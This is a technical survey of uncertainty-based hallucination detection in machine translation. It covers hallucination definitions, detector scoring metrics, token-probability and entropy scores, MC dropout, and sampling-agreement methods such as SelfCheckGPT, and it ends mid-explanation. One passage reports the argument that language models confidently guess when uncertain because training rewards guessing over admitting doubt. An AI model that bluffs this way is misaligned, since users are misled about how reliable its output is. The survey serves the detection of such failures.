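# Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection and Sampling Consistency in Machine Translation

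## Hallucination in machine translation and how detectors are scored

In machine translation, a hallucination is output that has little or nothing to do with the source sentence. It often reads well. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) describes a German–English system that translated a sentence about moving into one's room and opening the windows to enjoy the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The system gave the same translation for a sentence about mobile phones that can do almost anything except laundry and vacuuming. Someone who reads only English could not notice either mistake.

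Uncertainty-based detectors use the translation model's own behaviour to identify hallucinations. One family uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it produced. The other collects several outputs for the same sentence and measures how much they agree. Both assume that when a translation is detached from its source, the probabilities tend to be lower or the outputs more varied. How well this assumption holds depends a good deal on how hallucinations are defined and how detectors are scored, both of which vary between studies.

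### What counts as a hallucination

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins define hallucination by detachment from the source. A detached hallucination is a largely fluent translation that the source supports only in part or not at all. The translation about friendly hotel staff is fully detached, since nothing in the German corresponds to it. A strongly detached translation keeps some of the source. In one example, a complaint that bus and subway tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm, became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. An oscillatory hallucination erroneously repeats words or phrases. The paper's example is "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia", a translation of a German sentence explaining when one speaks of an aporia.

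This definition excludes omissions, where source content is missing from the translation, and ordinary mistranslations. A wrong name or date may do serious harm, but it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. The distinction matters for detection because a translation that omits half its source may contain only words that the other half supports, and none of them need look improbable.

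Other papers define hallucination differently. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) describes translations "completely untethered from the source material", but in practice it also counts outputs that are too short or that copy the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) excludes both of these and keeps the detached and oscillatory types, requiring a detached hallucination to be completely inadequate. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins added the strongly detached category because many of the fluent hallucinations they found kept some of the source.

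*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a later set of human labels across eighteen translation directions, uses a much finer standard. Annotators looked for individual words in the translation that correspond to nothing in the source. To separate these from mistranslations, they asked whether a suspect word and any source word it might come from belong to a common category of meaning, whether the two have a semantic connection, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. If all three answers were no, the word counted as a hallucination. Severity depends on how many words are hallucinated. One or two make a word-level hallucination, three or more make a partial one, and a full hallucination covers everything except perhaps a word or two.

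By this standard, "Hasta luego, amigo" contains a hallucination as a translation of "Bye," because nothing in the source matches "amigo". The annotators also marked the last two words of "presidente de la Cámara de Representantes", a translation of "Speaker of the House", though a competent translator might well have written them. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that some of the outputs they label are still possible translations. Neither example would plausibly count as a hallucination under the German–English scheme, which reserves the term for severe detachment from the source. A detector that doesn't flag "de Representantes" is therefore penalized on one dataset for a decision that would be scored as correct on the other.

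The term "hallucination" has broadened again with large language models, which translate by following a prompt and so can also fail by not following it. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts any output that departs from the constraints of the instruction or the source, including untranslated text and text in the wrong language. HalOmi excludes garbled and wrong-language outputs, on the grounds that a user can see at once that something is wrong.

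Outside translation, "hallucination" often means a confident error about facts, though usage varies. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Even if hallucinations are confident by definition, a detector based on uncertainty could still find them, because Kim and colleagues call a response confident when its wording expresses no doubt. The sentence about the hotel staff meets that condition whatever probability the model gave it.

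### How a model produces a translation

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence $x$ and the tokens already written. If $y$ is a translation of $L$ tokens, $y_k$ its token at position $k$ and $y_{<k}$ everything before that position, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

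$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, "staff" 0.5 after "The", and "were" 0.9 after "The staff". The opening "The staff were" then has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Each factor depends on both the source and the words generated so far, and the generated words can outweigh the source. After "The staff were very", for example, "friendly" is a likely next word even without a German sentence to translate. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, note that earlier studies had linked hallucinations to a low contribution from the source and too much reliance on the text already generated. A hallucination can therefore contain long runs of high-probability tokens, which is a problem for detectors that use probabilities.

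The translation a system produces depends on its decoding method as well as the model's probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used, there are too many possible sentences to score them all, so systems usually use beam search. It keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each by one token, retains the most probable results and repeats until the sentences are complete. The German–English system that produced the examples above and the multilingual model that produced the translations in HalOmi both kept five candidates at a time. Beam search returns the same translation every time for the same model and source. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.4 is chosen about four times in ten, and repeated runs can give different translations. Agreement-based detectors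 need sampling or another source of variation to give them different translations to compare.

Researchers treat a reference translation, usually made by a human translator, as correct. Many automatic quality measures compare a system's output with it. BLEU counts shared word sequences, chrF counts shared character sequences, and COMET uses a trained neural model.

### Internal and external detectors

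An internal detector uses only the model that produced the translation. Uncertainty-based detectors, which use the model's probabilities or repeated outputs, are one kind of internal detector. Others use attention weights, which determine how much each source word feeds into each step of the output, or an estimate of how much the source contributed overall. An external detector uses another trained model. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) uses this division and puts measures that need a reference translation in a separate group, called "oracles". Oracles serve only for analysis, because no reference is available when a user asks for a translation.

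Many external detectors are quality estimation models, which predict how good a translation is without a reference. One of them, CometKiwi, has more than 565 million parameters and was trained on over a million human quality ratings. Another, BLASER 2.0-QE, scores the similarity in meaning between source and translation from 1 to 5. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) converts that number into a hallucination score and flags every translation above a fixed threshold. Other detectors compare sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence across languages. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) tested general-purpose language models as judges.

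Internal detectors are attractive mainly because they need no further training data and work with almost any translation model. An external detector has to handle both languages, and one may not exist for a language with little available text. Quality estimation also measures something slightly different. A clumsy but faithful translation and a polished but irrelevant one may both deserve low scores, but a hallucination detector has to score the irrelevant one far lower. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins suspect that quality estimation models have trouble making this distinction because their training data contain few really bad translations.

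The division is not always clear. In their optimal transport paper, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues describe their detector as model-based. It compares the attention pattern of a new translation with stored patterns from good translations. In HalOmi, Dale and colleagues call it a "gray-area" method because it needs a collection of good translations, which may be hard to obtain for a low-resource language.

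### Scoring a detector

Nearly every detector gives each translation a score $s(x)$, written here so that a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. Users choose a threshold $\tau$ and flag the translation if $s(x) > \tau$. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Researchers can compare detectors across all thresholds or at one fixed point, and this choice affects how good a detector looks.

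Take five translations that a human has already labelled, in order of the risk score from some detector:

| Translation | Human label | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucination | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.7 |
| C | hallucination | 0.6 |
| D | correct | 0.3 |
| E | correct | 0.1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher risk score than a random non-hallucination. For example, if translations A and C are hallucinations and B, D and E are correct, there are six pairs of a hallucination and a correct translation. If the detector misorders only one pair, by scoring B above C, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

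Precision at 90% recall fixes the threshold instead. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are hallucinations. With only two hallucinations, catching at least 90% means catching both, so the threshold must be just below 0.6. The detector then flags A, B and C, and its precision is 2/3. FPR@90TPR, the false positive rate at a 90% true positive rate, uses the same threshold but measures the share of non-hallucinations that the detector flags, so lower is better. Here the detector flags one of the three non-hallucinations, B, which gives a rate of 33%.

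If the scores are distributed the same way but hallucinations are rarer, precision falls while AUROC and the false positive rate stay the same. For example, if each correct translation in the table were replaced by a hundred others with the same score, the detector would rank 500 of 600 pairs correctly, so its AUROC would still be 0.83 and its false positive rate would still be 33%. But to catch the two hallucinations it would also have to flag a hundred correct translations, and its precision would drop from 67% to about 2%. Precision figures therefore mean little without the proportion of hallucinations in the test set.

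AUROC can also hide a weakness at the threshold that matters. On the German–English labels, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.4 for Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability per token that a model gave its own translation. That is about the same as in the toy example, but the FPR@90TPR is 59% instead of the toy example's 33%. On the same labels, Dale and colleagues (2022) report a precision of 13.9% at 90% recall, so about one in seven flagged translations was a hallucination. The translations were hard cases, picked largely because some detector found them suspicious, so we should not expect the same rate of false alarms in everyday use.

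Some results use other measures. For each method, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins flagged roughly the worst-scoring 0.4% of translations and checked which hallucinations it had caught. HalOmi has several grades of severity, so the HalOmi paper extends AUROC to count every pair of translations with different labels. This credits a detector for ranking a full hallucination above a partial one, which ordinary AUROC would ignore. With only two labels, the extended version gives the same result as ordinary AUROC.

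### Why early detectors went unvalidated

All of these measures need a collection of known hallucinations, and for years hardly anyone had one. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, observe that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, possibly because a source sentence leaves a model less freedom. Earlier studies had reported rates between 0.2% and 2% on familiar kinds of text. At 0.2%, a researcher would have to read about 50,000 translations to find a hundred hallucinations. (The rarity holds mainly for languages with plenty of training data. The same paper found rates well above 10% in some low-resource directions.)

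So researchers made hallucinations more common. Raunak and colleagues perturbed the input by taking sentences that a model translated tolerably well and inserting a single common token at the start of each. If the new translation shared almost no wording with the old one, as measured by a version of BLEU, they counted it as a hallucination. They also corrupted training data, adding about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a German–English set of 160,000. When the corruption paired the same few English sentences with many unrelated German ones, the trained model translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's comment on a victory. In a 2020 study, Wang and Sennrich instead tested models on text from unfamiliar domains and judged the outputs by hand.

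These experiments taught researchers something about where hallucinations come from, but they had two defects as tests of detectors. First, translations were very often labeled as hallucinations because of low BLEU or chrF scores, without human judgment. A translation can score badly on overlap with a reference for many reasons, so a detector that agreed with these labels might only have learned to find poor translations. Second, a method that works on a perturbed model may fail on an unperturbed one. HalOmi later found that conclusions from perturbed translations were unlikely to carry over to unperturbed ones.

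Artificial examples can still be a useful starting point if the results are then checked on natural ones. For example, in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used perturbed sources to identify internal symptoms of hallucination, built a detector from those symptoms, and tested it on manually labelled translations from English to Chinese and from German to English.

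Studies of unfamiliar domains had used an unchecked rule that treated a chrF score below 1% as the mark of a hallucination. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that the rule worked badly on clean text, where it flagged only two of 1.3 million ordinary German–English translations. They then had professional translators label 3,415 of the model's outputs, creating the LfaN-Hall dataset.

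## Scores computed from token probabilities

A translation model computes a probability for every token it generates. The simplest uncertainty scores summarise these probabilities and require almost no extra computation. Other scores require more computation because they run the model again, with some of its units switched off or without the source sentence, and use the resulting probabilities.

### Seq-Logprob and the spread around it

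If $\ell_k = \log p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$ is the log-probability of token $k$, Seq-Logprob is the average over all $L$ tokens:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob}(y) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_L}{L}$$

The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more and more negative as the probability approaches 0. A Seq-Logprob close to 0 therefore means a confident model, and a detector reverses the sign so that higher means riskier. Here are two translations of four tokens and one of twenty, with invented probabilities:

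| Translation | Token probabilities | Product | Seq-Logprob | Standard deviation of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.47 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.9, twenty times | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0 |

The log-probabilities in A are about −0.11, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.36. Their sum is −0.79 and their mean is −0.20. In B they are −1.20, −0.51, −0.11 and −0.05, so the first token accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

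Translation C shows why the score divides by length. The model gave every token in C a probability of 0.9, yet C has the lowest product of the three because each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1. C looks like the riskiest translation when ranked by product but the safest when ranked by Seq-Logprob.

Averaging can hide a bad stretch in a long translation. If three of the twenty tokens in C had a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.9, its Seq-Logprob would be −0.33, still better than B's. Three invented words in an otherwise easy sentence could therefore go unnoticed.

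Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to recover some of what the average loses by also taking the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. Writing $\bar{\ell}$ for Seq-Logprob, the score is

$$\text{Sent-Std}(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(\ell_k - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 have the same Seq-Logprob as two with 0.25 and 1, but the standard deviations of their log-probabilities are 0 and 0.69. Computing the standard deviation doesn't require running the model again. Fomicheva and colleagues illustrate its use with two Estonian-to-English translations whose Seq-Logprob was nearly identical, at −0.50 and −0.48. Professional translators rated the quality of the first at 62 out of 100 and the second at 1. In the bad translation, the probabilities fluctuated, with very high values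 for common function words and low values for content words.

### Entropy, for one token and for whole translations

Neither score uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The other half might belong to a single alternative, or fifty alternatives might have 0.01 each. Entropy distinguishes the two cases:

$$H_k = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<k}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

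The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With one alternative the entropy is 0.69, and with fifty it is 2.65. Average token entropy is the mean of $H_k$ over the $L$ positions. It is based on the assumption that the model's choice is probably right when a few tokens hold most of the probability, and close to arbitrary when the distribution is nearly uniform. The score needs only the original run, but the software has to process the whole distribution at each step rather than one number.

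Token entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are at a position in the sentence, regardless of which token it outputs. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the model outputs another with a probability of 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, while the log-probability of the output token is −4.6. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared the two kinds of score on English–German translation, using the averaged predictions of ten models. They measured how well each score identified translations with low BLEU, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect. Log-probability scored 45.8 and average token entropy 28.1. The gap was much smaller for speech recognition on clean recordings, at 65.9 against 61.2. Their explanation is that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations but a recording has one correct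 transcript, so in translation the unchosen tokens mostly add irrelevant information. They acknowledge that BLEU is a weak standard here.

Predictive entropy can also cover whole translations:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

It is low when one translation dominates and high when the model spreads its probability over many. Nobody can compute this sum directly, since a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{45}$ sequences of just ten tokens. The usual estimate draws $S$ translations at random from the model and averages their negative log-probabilities:

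$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\log p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

Here $L^{(s)}$ is the length of sample $s$. Malinin and Gales divide by it because entropy can increase with sequence length. If three samples have a Seq-Logprob of −0.20, −0.47 and −0.80, the estimate is 0.49. A second estimate replaces each sample's log-probability with the average token entropy along that sample, and it tends to vary less when there are few samples. If a single output replaces the samples, the first estimate is the negative of Seq-Logprob and the second is average token entropy.

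Sampling requires generating $S$ translations instead of one. Malinin and Gales avoid this by reusing the candidates that beam search already keeps, weighting each by its probability. Both methods count two paraphrases as different outcomes. Semantic entropy, an agreement score, is meant to address this by grouping samples with the same meaning.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A model may spread its probability over many translations because it lacks the knowledge to translate a sentence, or because the sentence has several good translations. Only the first kind of uncertainty, called knowledge (or epistemic) uncertainty, is a warning sign. The second is called data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, and it can come from noisy training data as well as from having several valid translations. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) separate these two sources in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*.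 They found that models tend to spread too much probability over the possible translations, which leaves less for any particular one, good or bad.

A single distribution over tokens doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it. For example, two models choosing the next word might both give 0.5 to "sofa" and 0.5 to "couch", because either word will do. In another sentence, the first model might give 0.99 to "perch" and 0.01 to "candle", and the second model the reverse, because their predictions correspond to different meanings of the sentence. Averaging the models gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both sentences, so the log-probability of the chosen word (−0.69) and the entropy (0.69) are the same, although the models' predictions match only in the first sentence.

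With $M$ models, Malinin and Gales separate the two by subtraction:

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}} = \underbrace{H[\bar{p}\,]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{data}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the averaged distribution and $p_m$ is the distribution from model $m$. The difference $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. It is 0 for the sofa and about 0.64 for the perch. Seq-Logprob and average token entropy are computed from one run of one model, so they cannot measure this disagreement.

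The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what information the model receives. The English "you" can become *tu* or *vous* in French. If the model receives only "Are you coming?", more training can't resolve the ambiguity, but including the previous sentence might. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, notes more generally that uncertainty that looks irreducible in one setting may be reducible in another. Uncertainty can also depend on the language. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that when language models write Arabic, high token uncertainty may reflect the language's variability and complex word forms, so it does not necessarily indicate a hallucination.

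### MC dropout

Training ten models to find out where they disagree takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout takes less because it gets variation from a single model. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero during training so that the model does not fit its training data too closely. Systems normally turn it off when they translate, but MC dropout leaves it on and runs the model several times, so that each pass uses a slightly different network.

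Fomicheva and colleagues use these passes to rescore a translation that the model has already produced:

$$\text{D-TP}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{Seq-Logprob}_{\hat{\theta}_n}(y)$$

where $\hat{\theta}_n$ stands for the parameters as dropout has altered them in pass $n$. They dropped 30% of units, the same rate as in training, and used 30 passes, though anything beyond ten brought very little improvement. Because the translation stays fixed, a pass only has to score it. That costs less than generating a new translation each time, as agreement scores based on dropout must do. It does require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial translation service don't have.

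The argument for the extra passes is that ordinary probabilities are often too high for input unlike the training data. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this on an Estonian–English model, comparing text similar to its training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from it. Average Seq-Logprob barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, while the dropout average fell from −0.592 to −0.685, a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that dropout makes the score sensitive to unfamiliar text. The test did not measure hallucination directly, but models do hallucinate more on such text.

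D-TP still mixes the two sources of uncertainty, because it averages log-probabilities across passes, and these are all lower when a sentence has many good translations. The variance across passes is closer to a measure of disagreement alone. But it doesn't reflect how probable the translation was, so it is zero when every pass assigns the same low probability.

A failure that Malinin and Gales found shows most clearly how much the separation can matter. They fed French and German sentences to their ten English–German models, which often copied the input with high confidence. They then tested whether uncertainty scores could distinguish this foreign input from ordinary English. For French, the negative Seq-Logprob of the combined models had an AUROC of 18.5 (out of 100), far worse than chance, because the models were usually more confident about the French than the English. Mutual information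 reached 63.0. For English input with its words shuffled, the two scores had AUROCs of 82.7 and 96.4, respectively. Most definitions of hallucination exclude copied text, but this case shows that a model can be confident in a useless translation.

### Taking the source away

Since a hallucination is detached from its source, another approach is to measure how much the source affected each token. Dale and colleagues do this in HalOmi with a contrastive log-probability, which subtracts the log-probability of the same token when the source is empty:

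$$c_k = \log p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x) - \log p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, \varnothing)$$

Suppose a model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.8 with the source and 0.001 without it. The difference in log-probability is 6.7, so the source mattered. If the model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.6 with the source and 0.5 without it, after "The staff were very", the difference is only 0.18. Seq-Logprob would give the two words similar scores. The contrastive score requires one additional pass over the finished translation.

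Dale and colleagues used the contrastive score to look for individual hallucinated words, and it gave a better signal than ordinary log-probability for high-resource languages. Its weakness is that a low score means only that the source added little to the prediction, which is also true of many correct words that grammar and set phrases make predictable. After "in front", for example, "of" is likely whatever the German says, so its contrastive score will be close to zero.

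### Is a hallucinating model unconfident?

Most of these scores assume that a model is not confident when it hallucinates, which Guerreiro and colleagues state as a hypothesis in their German–English study. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical reason to expect this. It argues that language models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The paper is about false statements of fact, but a conventional translation model is in a similar position, since it has to output something for every source sentence.

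The most direct measurements come from simultaneous translation, in which the model starts writing before it has read the whole sentence. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, studied German–English models that read a fixed number of words before they begin. They counted an output word as hallucinated if an automatic alignment tool could not link it to any source word the model had read so far. They then compared the average probability and entropy of hallucinated words with those of all other words:

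| Source words read before starting | Probability: hallucinated | Probability: other | Entropy: hallucinated | Entropy: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 3.53 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 2.81 | 1.97 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 2.48 | 1.92 |

So the assumption holds on average. The same gap appears on sentences from the training data, which suggests that the models never learned to predict these words well, presumably because the part of the source they needed was not yet available. But the gap narrows as the model receives more of the source, and in ordinary translation it receives all of it. The label is also very loose. It marks 11.5% of the words even when the model has the full sentence, and Zhong and colleagues say that their analysis does not consider detached hallucinations. Because 0.57 is only an average, many hallucinated words could still have high probabilities.

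Individual translations show how the assumption fails. These are English–Spanish examples from HalOmi, in order of Seq-Logprob:

| English source | Spanish output | Human judgement | Seq-Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the "Speaker of the House" | Adds "de Representantes" | Contains a hallucination | −0.39 |
| A sentence about advertising "big guys" | Has the non-word "cygranos" for "big guys" | Contains a hallucination | −0.72 |
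| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | A full translation | Correct | −0.74 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | Correct | −1.99 |
| ":Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?") | Full hallucination | −2.18 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | Full hallucination | −2.40 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | −2.76 |

No threshold classifies all of these examples correctly, because a detector that catches the two full hallucinations can leave "Dios mío" unflagged but must flag "Kemet.", a perfect translation with the worst score of all. Dale and colleagues picked the examples by hand to illustrate successes and failures, so the table doesn't show how often each occurs.

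The correct translations with low scores are short. A long sentence contains many easy tokens that raise the average, while a single rare word like "Kemet" has no easy tokens. Very short inputs are also unusual in the model's training data. The other source of uncertainty also affects "Jeez", because it is slang with many possible meanings.

Conversely, the text already written can make a hallucination probable. Once the Spanish has reached "la Cámara", "de Representantes" is a natural continuation. The same can happen with longer passages. Guerreiro and colleagues examined 44 distinct fully detached translations. Only four were exact copies of reference translations in the training data, but the others contained long strings of words that were frequent there, which a model can continue with little help from the source. Zhong and colleagues removed source words and output words one at a time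 and measured the effect on the next word. They found that words that depended more on the output so far than on the source were more likely to be hallucinated.

This matters for Seq-Logprob because it averages over tokens. Translation B from the first table began with two improbable tokens and scored −0.47. If it continued fluently for another sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its score would rise to −0.13, better than that of translation A. The first two tokens would still have low probabilities, but the average would hide them. Checking tokens individually doesn't fully solve the problem, because good translations often have uncertain openings too. Dale and colleagues noticed that word-level log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of sentences.

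### Uncertainty signals inside language models

Researchers have recently studied the same question in large language models with many more scores. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four tasks with three fairly old and small open models. None of the tasks was translation. The closest used summaries, answers and descriptions in which human annotators had marked everything that the supplied text contradicted or did not support. Most scores worked moderately well or better on short factual questions, but most families of scores were close to chance on the task with a supplied text.

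In that task, longer responses contained hallucinations more often. For the largest model, the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, and counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores. Sequence probability still distinguished hallucinated responses from others of similar length for one of the models, but not for the other two. It was still one of the better scores across all the tasks, and Agnimo and colleagues recommend it as a baseline that takes little compute. Scores that, like contrastive log-probability, compare probabilities with and without the input were often near the bottom.

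Such mixed results may arise because token probabilities leave out information the model has. Liang and colleagues describe four levels at which uncertainty can be measured: the contributions of individual components, the hidden states (internal vectors that are the sums of those contributions), the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each can be computed from the one before, but each step discards information. For instance, a model normalises its hidden state before turning it into probabilities, so two states that differ only in magnitude produce the same probabilities.

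To see whether the lost information is useful, Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. For one model on a set of trivia questions, features from token probabilities and sampled meanings gave an AUROC of 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which Seq-Logprob misses. For the other two models, the gain on the same questions was 0.005 or less. The classifiers also need labelled examples, unlike simple probability scores.

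Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, intervene in the model to measure how stable an answer's internal basis is. Their method resembles MC dropout, but its interventions target the mechanisms that support the answer. Across three open models and five question-answering datasets, wrong and uncertain answers were more sensitive to the interventions, and the measure provided information that ordinary output-based scores did not. When the researchers taught the models new facts, those the models learned correctly became more robust.

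It is unclear whether any of this carries over to translation, because a translation can be wrong in ways unrelated to missing facts. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers, of which 146 tested whether uncertainty predicts correct answers. Only 11 tested whether it predicts that an output is grounded in the text supplied to the model, a property that hallucinated translations lack.

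## Scores computed from agreement among samples

The other family of uncertainty-based detectors has the model generate $N$ alternative translations of the same sentence, measures how similar they are, and combines the similarities into one score. Close agreement counts as a sign of reliability. The intuition, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, is that when the model has no good translation readily available, the candidates it might produce can be very diverse.

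In an example from Fomicheva and colleagues, an Estonian–English model's outputs varied more under dropout for a sentence it had translated badly than for one it had translated well. The model translated a sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout switched on, it wrote about a silver bullet, a "silver greed", a penny and a carpenter, and in one run about a puzzle caught in "the chicken's gavel and the coffin". The well-translated sentence was about a split between internal and external viewpoints. Two of its four dropout runs added "however", one of these also changed "split" to "gap", and the other two changed nothing.

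Designing such a score involves three choices: how to make the model vary its output, whether to compare the samples with one another or with the translation the user receives (the delivered translation), and how to measure similarity. These choices are largely independent, so a similarity measure from one method usually works with samples from another.

### Producing the alternatives

With MC dropout, each translation comes from a slightly different network, so disagreement comes partly from gaps in what the model has learned. It also arises when two correct wordings, such as "cancelled" and "called off", are almost equally probable, because a small change in the parameters can switch the model from one to the other. Fomicheva and colleagues treat such disagreement as useful information, since a sentence with many possible translations may be ambiguous or complex.

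Sampling leaves the network alone and draws each token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draws are:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w} p(w)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, the first rises to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied but worse samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for detecting wrong answers to questions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of 1, excluded the least likely tokens, and found that the results were not very sensitive to such details.

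Unlike dropout, sampling requires only the output text, so it also works with a commercial system that reveals no probabilities.

### Two scores from dropout translations

Fomicheva and colleagues compare the dropout translations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ with one another. Their score, D-Lex-Sim, is the mean similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{D-Lex-Sim} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\text{sim}(h_i, h_j)$$

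(The formula in their paper uses a divisor half as large, which doubles every score but does not change the ranking.) The similarity measure is METEOR, which matches the words of two sentences and also counts related word forms and synonyms as matches in languages for which it has the resources.

MC-DSim, which Guerreiro and colleagues tested as a hallucination detector, compares each dropout translation with the delivered translation $y$:

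$$\text{MC-DSim} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sim}(h_i, y)$$

It also uses METEOR, with ten alternatives. The score's name stands for dissimilarity, but the formula measures similarity, so a low value suggests a hallucination.

The two scores can disagree when the delivered translation is a hallucination but the ten alternatives are correct and nearly identical. D-Lex-Sim does not use the delivered translation, so it is high and misses the hallucination, while MC-DSim is low and detects it. This can happen in practice because dropout often yields a good translation of a sentence for which the model first produced a hallucination. If the delivered translation is correct but the alternatives differ widely from one another, both scores are low and raise a false alarm.

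### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduces several scores for language models whose probabilities users cannot see. Each score compares a sentence $r$ from the delivered response with $N$ sampled responses to the same prompt. A higher score means less consistency.

One variant uses BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two sentences with vectors that represent each word in context. It finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to $r$ and averages over the samples:

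$$S_{\text{BERT}}(r) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{k}\,\text{BERTScore}(r, s^n_k)$$

where $s^n_k$ is sentence $k$ of sample $n$. A translation of a single sentence usually leaves only one sentence per sample to choose from. The score is then MC-DSim turned upside down, with sampling in place of dropout and word vectors in place of METEOR.

Another variant uses only word counts. It pools the words of the response $r$ and all the samples, estimates each word's probability from its share of the pool, and takes the negative log-probability of the rarest word in $r$. If the response and ten samples have five words each, a word that occurs once in every text has a probability of 11/55 and scores 1.6, while a word that occurs only once, in the response, has a probability of 1/55 and scores 4.0. A third variant uses one model to write multiple-choice questions about the response and another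 to answer them from each sample, then measures how often the answers differ.

The two strongest variants ask whether the samples support the sentence. One of them uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are its raw scores for entailment and contradiction between sample $S^n$ and sentence $r$, the result is

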